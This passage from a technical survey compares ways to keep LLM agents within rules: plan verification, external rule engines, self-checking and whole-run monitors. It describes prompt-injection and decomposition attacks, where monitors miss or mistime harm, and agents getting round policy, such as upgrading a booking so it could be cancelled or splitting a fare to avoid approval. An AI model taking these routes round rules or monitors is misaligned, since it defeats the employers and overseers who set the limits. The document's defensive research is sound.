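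A language model that checks plans may repeat the planner's mistakes, so the guide recommends a different prompt or a different model for the verifier. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a verifier, which also takes account of the user. For example, advice to take a common painkiller is harmless for most adults but may be dangerous for someone on blood thinners. The verifier passes the plan, restricts the tools, or sends the plan back. It depends on a profile that another model infers from past conversations, so it can miss a risk the user never mentioned.

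Planning first also gives some protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent will read. Suppose Dana's assistant opens an email with instructions to forward her travel documents to a stranger. In a ReAct loop, the model may adopt this as its next task. With plan-then-execute, the assistant chose its steps before it opened the email, so the email can't add a new one. It can still corrupt a planned step, for example if the assistant copies the email's text into a message to Dana's manager.

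The drawback is that the plan is rigid. If the train turns out to be full, the plan fails unless the assistant can make a new one. The new plan needs its own check, and by then the assistant has read data that an attacker may have written.

Adding conditions to a plan makes it less rigid and easier to check early. To comply with norm n1 without knowing the fare, Dana's assistant could write: "Look up the fare. If it is at most 500 euros, buy the ticket. Otherwise ask the manager, and buy only after approval." A checker can then establish that no branch breaks n1, whatever the fare is.

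### Soteria: proving that a plan follows the rules

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a system that checks plans with branches. A Soteria plan is a graph. Each node is a stage of the task, and each edge leads to another stage, usually by way of a tool call. Conditions on the edges determine which ones the agent may take. The planner writes the graph in a small programming language, and a program verifier called Dafny then tries to prove three things before the agent calls any tool:

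- Every tool call meets the tool's requirements, such as a valid reservation number.
- The plan has no dead ends, where none of the conditions holds.
- Every path through the plan obeys the policy.

He and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who wants to cancel a flight reservation. In a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent must first check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The planner's first draft looks up the reservation, calculates its age, and cancels if the booking is recent enough. The draft leaves out the check for flown flights. The rule about that check reads roughly:

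∀c ∃f: f ≺ c ∧ reservation(f) = reservation(c) ∧ result(f) = true

Here c is any cancellation, f is a check that no flight has been flown, and ≺ means "happens before". The verifier follows each path through the plan and logs the calls the agent would make. On the path that cancels the reservation, the log contains c but no f, so the proof fails. Soteria reports the broken rule to the planner, which adds the missing check.

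The planner can retry up to eight times. If some rules remain unproved, Soteria uses the best plan so far and warns the agent about those rules.

Soteria can then hold the agent to the corrected plan in a strict mode, which allows only the calls that the plan lists for the current stage. The published trace goes as follows:

| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Look up the reservation | Soteria allows it. |
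| Cancel the reservation | Soteria blocks it and lists the actions available at this stage. |
| Check for flown flights | The customer hasn't flown any. |
| Calculate the booking's age | It is 12 hours, so the plan takes the branch that cancels. |
| Cancel the reservation | The cancellation goes through. |
| Call another tool | Soteria drops the call because the plan has ended. |

Strict mode also blocks harmless departures from the plan. If the customer asks about a second reservation halfway through, the agent can't look it up because the plan doesn't include that step. A guided mode shows the agent the remaining steps but lets it call any tool, so it can look up the second reservation. In this mode, a run-time monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, given the calls made so far.

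Checking the whole plan helps with duties too. Under one of Soteria's rules, an agent must read a file back after writing it. No single tool call breaks this rule, but a verifier can reject a plan that leaves out the read. In guided mode, an agent can still skip the read even if its plan includes it, and the monitor detects this only when the task ends.

Other plan checks track where data goes. *SPA* (2026) labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and follows the labels through the plan in one pass. It rejects a plan that would send a tool data whose labels exceed the tool's limits. If the plan branches on confidential data, the steps in that branch inherit the label. This could catch the scheduling assistant that reveals a confidential interview through the slot it offers, if the choice of slot is a branch in the written plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) uses a model checker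 to test plans against rules about the order of steps and the flow of data. When a plan fails, the checker returns an example run that breaks the rule, which the agent can use to repair the plan.

### How well did Soteria work?

He and colleagues tested the guided mode on 207 tasks: 50 from τ²-bench's airline domain, 114 from its retail domain, and 43 that involve files, documents and command lines. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule.

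| Model | Airline, no guardrail | Airline, Soteria | Shop, no guardrail | Shop, Soteria | Files, no guardrail | Files, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% | 62.0% | 34.2% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

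Soteria also did better than three other guardrails with every model and every set of tasks. Its agents broke no rules, but this follows from the design, since the monitor blocks violations of the same 98 rules that the researchers used for scoring. They wrote the rules with a language model's help, checked them by hand, and corrected some while auditing the results. The count of violations would miss any harm that the rules don't cover.

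Such a harm occurs in one of the airline conversations, where an agent without a guardrail upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their formal rule accepts any reservation that a lookup shows as business class, so an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and checked for flown flights would satisfy both cancellation rules.

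If runs that broke rules are counted too, Opus completed 53.5% of the shop tasks without a guardrail and 90.4% under Soteria, so the gain there doesn't depend on the scoring rules. Without a guardrail, Opus had often collected everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change, whereas under Soteria the plan specified when to act. On the file tasks, the total fell from 30.2% to 18.6%, so Soteria made more of Opus's work compliant but reduced the amount it finished.

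He and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: completed safely | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 29 | 34% | 25 | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan built from sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
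| The same, with the run-time monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification by itself prevented few violations. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans built from sub-plans passed verification, so most of the 12 violations in the fourth row probably happened because the agent departed from its plan, not because the plan was bad.

The experiment did not test the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan contributes. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, a run-time check that doesn't use a plan. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec averaged 48.0% safe completion and Soteria 50.8%, with overlapping confidence intervals, though Soteria had only three planning retries in these runs. The gap was much larger in the single main run with Opus, where AgentSpec reached 56% and Soteria 88%. A stronger model may make better use of a plan, but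 one run is limited evidence.

Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raised the average price of an airline task from 3 to 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents with Opus. The file tasks need only one plan each, and Soteria lowered the cost with Opus from 97 to 43 cents because Opus wasted fewer steps. The researchers spent a few hours writing and checking the rules for each set of tasks.

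### AgenticRei: a rule engine outside the model

Soteria's rules mostly concern the order of calls and the data passed between them. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, wanted a policy language that could also express duties, waivers and conflicts between authorities. Their system, AgenticRei, is an action check with three steps:

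1. It intercepts a tool call or a message to another agent and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. For example: the payments agent, execute a payment, a high-value transaction.
2. A rule engine compares these with the policy. It answers "permit", "prohibit" or, if no rule applies, "default-deny". An error or a timeout also leads to default-deny.
3. The system carries out the action or blocks it. If a permitted action creates an obligation, the system adds the obligation to the result that the model reads.

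The language model plays no part in deciding whether an action is allowed, so if an attacker gets it to attempt a forbidden payment, the payment is still refused.

Attaching duties to permissions helps with neglected duties, which subgoal checks tend to miss. An AgenticRei policy could tie the purchase of Dana's ticket to a duty to register her trip, so the assistant would be reminded of the duty when it buys the ticket. The system records a deadline for each obligation and raises an alert if the deadline passes, but it can't make the agent comply.

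Joshi and colleagues work through a policy for a payments agent. One rule prohibits high-value payments. Another permits payments that a named treasury authority has approved, and it takes priority over the prohibition. A permitted payment creates a duty to file a report with the US authorities within 15 days, unless the recipient belongs to an exempt class. Raising the threshold for high-value payments requires a recorded change to the policy, so nobody can quietly raise it in a configuration file.

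The example also shows the risk of default-deny. The policy's only permission requires the treasury's approval, so, read literally, the policy would block even a five-dollar payment made without approval. A real policy would need another permission for ordinary payments.

Rules can cover whole classes of resources. If a policy forbids reading protected health information and someone later adds genetic test results to that class, the rule applies to them without being rewritten. This saves work and prevents some omissions, but someone still has to classify the new records correctly.

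The prototype made each decision in under 10 milliseconds, most of it spent communicating with the rule engine. Joshi and colleagues report no tests of how many violations the prototype prevents, how often agents fulfil their obligations or how much work they finish. The prototype also only simulates credential verification.

The engine's rules describe stable policy and don't include a history of the session, so AgenticRei, as described, would permit both of Dana's 310-euro tickets. It comes closest to a subgoal check when one agent delegates to another. If the assistant asks a second agent to "log in as the manager", the subgoal is in the message, and AgenticRei can refuse to deliver it.

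### Letting the model reason about the rules

Some designers put the rules in the model's instructions and have the model check its own actions against them. They then don't have to translate the rules into a formal language, and the model may be able to apply a rule's purpose to a case that the rule's author didn't foresee.

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of checking with agents that manage a supermarket's supply chain. Before each important action, the agent reviews four layers of rules: those for all agents, for the workflow, for its own role and for temporary situations such as a supplier's failure. If rules conflict, those in the higher layer take precedence. The agent writes down its reasoning, then goes ahead, changes the action or passes the decision to a person.

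The researchers ran four scenarios ten times each, with different wording. The agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, and each check added 0.65 seconds on average. They involved a person in 19 of the 20 runs that required it, and never when it wasn't required. In the remaining run, one of ten with a 45,000-dollar order, the agent didn't ask for approval, although the rules required it for anything above 10,000 dollars. In both errors, the agent had found the right rules but then reasoned to the wrong conclusion.

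Bandara and colleagues conclude that reasoning about rules produces more robust compliance than external enforcement, but they didn't test external enforcement. Their evidence that the model can handle unforeseen cases is also weak, because it comes from a scenario in which the agent refused to contact an unregistered supplier, which one of its rules already prohibited. For the large order, a line of code comparing the amount with 10,000 would have been more reliable.

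Springdrift, the email-writing agent that Brady ran for 23 days, divides the work differently. A language model scores a proposed action on several features, and fixed rules turn the scores into a verdict. Each feature has an importance and a magnitude, which measures how badly the action falls short:

D′ = sum of (importance × magnitude) / highest possible sum

In one example, an email contains internal links and technical details that outsiders shouldn't receive. It scores 64 out of 125, or 0.51, just above the email agent's rejection threshold of 0.50. If the model had rated the magnitude of the links 3 instead of 4, the score would have been 0.47, which wouldn't have been enough by itself to reject the email.

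In doubtful cases, Springdrift also compares norms on 14 levels, with ethics at the top, then law, and etiquette near the bottom. A norm on a higher level generally overrides one on a lower level. Brady tested all 7,056 pairs of norm types, and the rules gave a consistent answer for each. Half of the pairs were easy because at least one norm concerned an impossible action and so had no effect.

These tests cover the fixed rules but not the model's scores. During the 23 days, the checks rejected or required changes to 37% of the 4,835 items they evaluated. That figure isn't an error rate, because Brady was still adjusting the thresholds and nobody established how many of the verdicts were right.

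### What carries over from BDI agents

Soteria and AgenticRei have much in common with norm-aware BDI agents. Both state their norms explicitly, outside the plans. AgenticRei's priorities serve the same purpose as BOID's. Soteria's sub-plans, such as one for cancellations and one for refunds, resemble a BDI agent's plan library, and they help for a similar reason, which is that the planner doesn't have to write everything from scratch. When it had to do so in the test with GPT-5.4-mini, only 38 of 60 plans passed verification.

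Plan-then-execute also gives an LLM agent a point of commitment, which a ReAct loop lacks. The commitment is weaker than in a BDI agent, where the program runs its stored plan. An LLM executor reads the plan as part of its instructions and can depart from it, as Hirzel and Jabbarvand's programming agents sometimes did. Strict mode removes this difference by making the plan control what the agent can do, but it also removes much of the flexibility that makes language models useful.

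New subgoals can arise after the check. A customer may make a further request, or the executor may be a ReAct agent that breaks down a broad step such as "sort out the booking" as it goes. Soteria reduces the first problem by planning again at each turn, but its verifier starts each plan with an empty log. If Dana asks for the outward ticket in one message and the return ticket in the next, two separate plans could each pass.

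The second problem also affects steps that Soteria leaves to the model's judgement, such as choosing suitable flights. The verifier assumes that the result will meet a stated condition, for example that every flight has enough seats, and Soteria tests the result against that condition at run time. Neither the verifier nor the run-time test examines how the model made its choice.

### How strong is the evidence?

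Dantas and colleagues conducted a systematic review, with search terms and selection criteria fixed in advance. They searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 records and included 38 studies. Fifteen of these involve checks before execution, eight during it and six afterwards. The other nine don't specify when checking happens, and six of those are surveys or general work on agents.

Of the 15 early checks, five only translate requirements into formal rules, three verify program code, and seven deal with agents' plans, workflows or policies before execution. These seven can give strong guarantees, but mostly for workflows specified in advance, whereas most LLM agents plan as they go. Run-time checks can follow such agents, but their guarantees cover only one or a few steps. Checks by language models are flexible but give no guarantees.

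Dantas and colleagues assessed nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine for rating how certain a body of evidence is. They gave seven the lowest rating, "very low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings, such as the single study of 18 workflows behind the claim about AgentProof's speed.

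The other two claims, both rated "moderate", are that no LLM agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that language models usually write formal rules with correct syntax. Neither is about whether checking a plan makes an agent safer.

The review itself has weaknesses. One person did the original screening. When the team repeated the search in September, three reviewers agreed well on which records to include, but the search found only 13 of the original 38 studies. It also found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

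Soteria and AgenticRei appeared too late for the review. Soteria would probably rate somewhat better than most claims in the review, because He and colleagues released their code, tested models from three companies and repeated one experiment five times. But it is a single study, and its tasks are simulated. Under the review's criteria, each of these weaknesses lowers the rating by one level, so together they lower it from "high" to "low".

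## Does monitoring the whole run work better than checking subgoals?

An agent can pass every check on its plan and then do something different. A monitor is a separate system that reads the agent's run as it happens and can flag or stop it, so it can respond to what the agent actually does. But it has less time to respond than a subgoal check, because the agent may be one step from doing harm.

### Three choices that define a monitor

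Pramod and colleagues, a group at Oxford, define a monitor by three choices:

1. What it reads. This could be only the latest message, or everything in the run so far.
2. How often it judges. It could judge after every message, or only when the agent has written something.
3. What it scores. It could rate how malicious the whole task looks, or only the agent's latest action.

Each time the monitor judges a run, it gives a suspicion score, here from 1 to 10. It first flags the run when a score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful runs but also flags more harmless ones.

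A subgoal check fits the same scheme. It reads a new subgoal, sometimes with the parent goal and a record of earlier steps. It runs once per subgoal, before the agent looks for a plan, and scores whether the subgoal would break a norm. A designer can therefore move gradually between a subgoal check and a whole-run monitor. If Dana's assistant announces each step and waits for a monitor to judge it, the monitor does nearly the same job as a subgoal check with a full record of earlier steps.

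The two methods still judge the agent's behaviour by different standards. A subgoal check applies written norms, while most of the monitors in the Oxford tests relied on a language model's own judgement of what is harmful. Such a monitor may detect a harm that nobody listed, but it won't apply the employer's 500-euro limit unless someone adds it to the instructions.

### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts that covers decomposition attacks and prompt injections.

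| Kind of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Harmful tasks split into parts | 582 |
| The same tasks with unrelated harmless requests mixed in | 582 |
| Ordinary tasks with several parts | 583 |
| Split harmful tasks that the agent refuses partway through | 1,644 |
| Prompt injections that the agent obeys | 1,881 |
| Prompt injections that the agent ignores | 947 |

The split tasks came from an existing dataset, and the language model Gemma 4 generated the agent's replies and simulated the tools' outputs. For prompt injection, Gemma 4 continued recorded runs from AgentDojo.

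Earlier tests mostly measured whether a monitor flagged a harmful run, not when it did. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when the agent acts on the overall harmful goal.

In one run of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent drafts an email at message 14 to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending the email, and it then collects the replies and logs in as an employee. At message 67 it announces that it will send the company's financial data to the attacker, and at message 68 it does so. The harm window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag at message 14 is too early, because a draft hasn't harmed anyone, and a flag at message 71 is too late. The median window is 10 messages long for split tasks and only 2 for prompt injections.

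### How much does memory help?

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were sets of instructions for a general language model, and three used guard models. The table shows how four of the configurations did on split tasks, with Gemma 4 as the monitor. AUC measures how well a monitor ranks harmful runs above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show results when the monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

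| What the monitor reads and scores | AUC | Harmful runs flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action in it | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Full history; the intent of the whole task | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Full history; the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious quotes that another model call picks from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

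The memoryless monitor in the top row is the closest of the four to a memoryless subgoal check, because the agent usually announces a step before calling a tool. It missed about 22% of harmful runs, while the two monitors that read the full history missed 4% to 6%, so a memoryless check is weaker but still has some use.

The gap varies by model. On split tasks without unrelated requests, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90.0% of harmful runs when it judged single messages and 96.7% when it judged the whole task from the full history. For Mistral Small 3.2, the figures were 35.0% and 95.3%. Mixing unrelated requests into the tasks lowered the share Gemma 4 flagged by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

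The benchmark probably overstates how well the memoryless monitor works, because many of the agent's actions look harmful on their own even though the user's individual requests don't. Sending a phishing email to a company's staff, for example, is harmful whatever came before it. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful runs, the model that labelled the data found no action that was harmful in itself, and the researchers left those runs out of the last two columns. Memory probably matters most in such runs. The 78.4% is therefore a poor guide to cases like Dana's two 310-euro tickets, or to the tasks in DecompBench, whose parts rarely look suspicious.

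Memory also takes more computation. A memoryless monitor reads each message once, whereas a monitor with the full history rereads everything each time it judges. In a run of 30 messages of 200 tokens each, the memoryless monitor reads 6,000 tokens, and one that rereads the history at every message reads 93,000. Asking the monitor to reason at length before scoring was a worse use of computation. With Qwen3.6, the monitor wrote 38 to 113 times as much text, and the AUC fell slightly. With Gemma 4, it wrote 49 to 80 times as much, and the AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.036.

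### Why the flags came too early

The best monitors placed their first flag inside the harm window in only about half of the harmful runs (49.5% with Gemma 4 and 53.8% with Qwen3.6). Most of the other flags were early, and very few were late.

Those percentages are also biased upward, because the researchers picked the threshold that gave each monitor the best timing on the test runs. When they set thresholds in advance on a separate tenth of the harmless runs, the ranking changed. Averaged over 500 random splits with Gemma 4, the memoryless monitor's first flag fell inside the window in 32.7% of harmful runs, compared with 26.0% for the monitor that judged the latest action with the full history. A monitor with the full history may raise its first flag too early, while the agent is still preparing.

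Early flags aren't necessarily mistakes. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's credentials, which the labels deliberately exclude from the harm window. Most employers would want an agent to stop at that stage. Two more flags fell on steps that were already harmful, and only one had no good reason behind it.

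For the same reason, the harm window is a poor way to evaluate a subgoal check. A check that blocked the subgoal "write an email that gets staff to reveal their passwords" might prevent the whole attack, yet its flag would count as too early.

### Judging the action instead of the conversation

The monitor that rated the whole task had the highest AUC of the four on split tasks, but on prompt injections its AUC fell to 0.521, barely better than chance. Another monitor, which read the same history but rated only the agent's latest action, had an AUC of 0.985. It flagged 99.7% of the harmful runs, and in 94.9% the first flag came inside the window.

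The attacker's instruction appears in every prompt-injection run, including those where the agent ignores it. A monitor that rates the conversation reacts to the instruction either way, and this one gave the top score to 63% of the runs where the agent did nothing wrong. Llama Guard 4, a guard model, had a milder form of the problem. Its AUC fell from 0.913 on split tasks to 0.803 on prompt injections, and none of its categories describes an agent following an instruction that its user never gave.

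This result is encouraging for subgoal checks, which judge what the agent intends to do. If a malicious email leads Dana's assistant to adopt the subgoal "send the travel documents to this address", a check can reject that subgoal without reading the email. Even the memoryless monitor scored 0.921 on prompt injections.

### Alarms about agents that were going to refuse

Monitors also flagged many runs in which the agent went on to refuse. The researchers took 548 harmful runs, cut each one off at the point where the agent first committed to harm, and put a refusal there. With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the edited runs with most models. Nearly all of those flags came before the refusal.

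The monitor that rated the whole task did much worse. With nine of the ten models tested, it flagged 82% to 99% of these runs, and the refusal itself usually scored above 8 out of 10. When the agent wrote that it wouldn't continue because the requests looked like fraud, the monitor treated this as further evidence of fraud.

A provider might still want to know about such users, since their goal was harmful. But stopping an agent that was going to refuse prevents no harm, and each flag takes up a reviewer's time. A subgoal check avoids part of this problem, because an agent that declines a step never posts a subgoal for it.

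### How far the benchmark can be trusted

A false positive rate of 10% would be too high for most services. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 runs are harmful. A monitor that catches 96% of them would flag 96 harmful runs and up to 9,990 harmless ones, in which case fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. A stricter threshold often wasn't possible. With Gemma 4, five of the six pairings of the three main monitors with the two kinds of attack had no usable threshold that kept false positives to 2%.

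The data have weaknesses too. Gemma 4 wrote or completed every run, so the runs may be more alike than real ones. It was also given the harmful goal when it wrote the split tasks, although hiding the goal in a test on 50 runs barely changed one monitor's results. Claude Opus 5 marked where the harm began, and a second model chose exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 runs.

Pramod and colleagues had a language model reword stored runs to avoid detection, which rarely worked. They did not test the monitors against a live attacker, who could adapt to them by also changing what the agent does. Monitors that companies already use have had gaps.

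The transcripts are also fixed, so a flag could not change what happened next. Measuring how much harm a monitor would prevent, or how much useful work it would interrupt, would require a running agent rather than this benchmark.

### Guards that read the history before each call

Like action checks, StepGuard and TS-Guard judge each tool call before it runs, but they also read the agent's earlier steps, as monitors do.

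Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard partly on runs that begin with the same steps, after which the agent acts safely in one and unsafely in another. They also included harmless runs that used the same tools, so that the model would learn to judge an action in context instead of reacting to the tool's name. StepGuard cut the success rate of attacks from 25.1% to 1.2% on AgentDojo, with no loss of useful work. On AgentDyn, it cut the rate from 21.2% to 9.3%, but the score for useful work also fell, from 73.3 to 66.7. Each check took 0.6 seconds on AgentDojo, and the checks together took about 7% of the time for a task.

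*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TS-Guard, also tested two ways of responding when a guard finds a problem. In one version, *ToolSafe* puts TS-Guard into LlamaFirewall, which stops the run. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall as a combination of a jailbreak detector, a check against the agent's stated goal and a scan for insecure code. In the other version, TS-Guard adds its objection to the text the agent reads, and the agent can choose another action. The table gives the results on AgentDojo for an agent running on GPT-4o, an older model.

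| Response to an unsafe call | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Explain the objection to the agent | 1.2% | 42.8% |

With the explanation, the agent finished more legitimate work than without a guard, probably because the attacks no longer diverted it. LlamaFirewall also filters incoming text, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. But the details of the objection clearly mattered in another test with a different agent, where attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time with the full explanation and 26.0% with only a safety rating. A subgoal check has the norm and the parent goal on record, so it is well placed to give such explanations.

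*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker modelled on ToolSafe. The agent ran on Qwen3-30B and received written instructions for common tasks, such as uploading a file. The instructions were harmless, but they made the agent more likely to act on harmful requests. The checker judged each tool call and ended the run if it blocked one.

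| Benchmark | Runs with an unsafe action, no checker | Runs with an unsafe action, checker | Harmless tasks completed, no checker | Harmless tasks completed, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 86.7% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| AgentHarm | 30.7% | 6.9% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Computer use | 66.2% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

With the checker, the agent achieved the harmful goal in only 3.1% of runs on the computer tasks, but it took at least one unsafe action in 20.0% of them. If a single action can do serious damage, the 20.0% figure matters more.

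### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to test a subgoal check and a whole-run monitor with the same agent on the same tasks. In the closest comparison, Zheng and colleagues gave several guards one set of tests on judging whether a completed run was unsafe and another on judging a single step. The table shows average accuracy.

| Guard | Designed to judge | Accuracy on whole runs | Accuracy on single steps |
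|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | Whole runs | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| ShieldAgent | Whole runs | 76.4% | 60.8% |
| Safiron | Plans | 56.4% | 65.3% |
| TS-Guard | Single steps | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | Both | 83.0% | 84.8% |

Guards designed for whole runs did badly on single steps, so a designer can't assume that a guard that monitors whole runs well will also work well as an early check. Safiron's low scores are weak evidence about plan checks, because neither set of tests included the kind of plan it was designed to check. The two sets also contain different tasks, so a higher score in one column doesn't mean that checking at that point works better.

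### When is it better to check early?

An early check is most useful when the rule is clear and the first harmful action would be hard to undo. If the assistant logs in as the manager, for example, a monitor that judges only completed steps will flag the login too late. Even a monitor that judges in time has little room for error when the harm window is two messages long. Refusing a subgoal also lets the assistant look for another way, whereas stopping a run halfway may leave a trip half booked.

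The argument for monitoring is strongest when no single subgoal reveals the problem. A monitor with the full history has a record of both 310-euro tickets, and at the end of a run it can detect that nobody registered the trip. It also works when an agent doesn't declare its subgoals, or declares them and then does something else. Because it doesn't need a written norm for every case, it might detect that the assistant is deleting receipts during an audit, even though the subgoal "tidy the records" passed the check.

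Some of these advantages come from memory, and a designer can add memory to an early check too. Keeping a running total for each trip takes less computation than having a language model reread the run, but someone has to know in advance that the total matters.

The table compares the four kinds of check in their usual forms.

| | Subgoal check | Plan check | Action check | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
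| Information | The new subgoal, and sometimes its parent goal | All the planned steps and branches | One tool call with its exact inputs | Everything in the run so far |
| Timing | Before the agent looks for a plan | Before the agent carries out any of the plan | Just before each action | Throughout the run, before or after each action |
| Memory | None, unless the designer adds a record | The current plan, but often not earlier ones | None in simple versions; StepGuard and TS-Guard read the history | The whole run, but usually not other runs |
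| Cost | Low with coded rules; otherwise a model call per subgoal | Low for one fixed plan; can grow exponentially if the check explores every option | Milliseconds with coded rules; about 0.6 seconds with StepGuard | High, because a model rereads a growing history |
| Typical failure | Passes parts that do harm only in combination | The agent departs from the approved plan | The agent tries another route to the same goal | Flags too many harmless runs |

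### Using early checks and a monitor together

The typical failures differ, so a designer has good reason to use more than one kind of check. Soteria's results support this, because verifying plans prevented few violations until the researchers added a run-time monitor.

Combining an early check with a monitor helps more when they miss different runs. Suppose the early check misses 22% of harmful runs and the monitor misses 4%. If their mistakes are independent, the combination misses only about 0.9%. If every run that the monitor misses also gets past the early check, the combination still misses 4%. Two checks that use the same language model will probably miss many of the same runs, so adding written rules to a monitor helps more than adding a second copy of it.

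False alarms also add up. If the subgoal check and the monitor each flag 10% of harmless runs, together they could flag as many as 20%. The subgoal check should therefore enforce a short list of clear rules that rarely block harmless work, and leave doubtful cases to the monitor.

For Dana's assistant, the early check could rule out using other people's accounts, and an action check could keep a running total for each trip. The monitor would read the whole run and judge the assistant's latest action. If the monitor raised only mild suspicion, the assistant could continue with steps that are easy to undo, such as comparing trains, and wait for a person's approval before it pays or deletes anything. Early flags would then cause less disruption, although a person would still have to review them.

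The monitor should also receive every subgoal that the early check refused. An assistant might try to log in as the manager, then try to reset the manager's password, and, after being refused both times, split the fare into two tickets. If the record left out the refusals, it would contain only two ordinary purchases. A monitor that saw the refusals could recognise the purchases as a third attempt to get round the approval rule.
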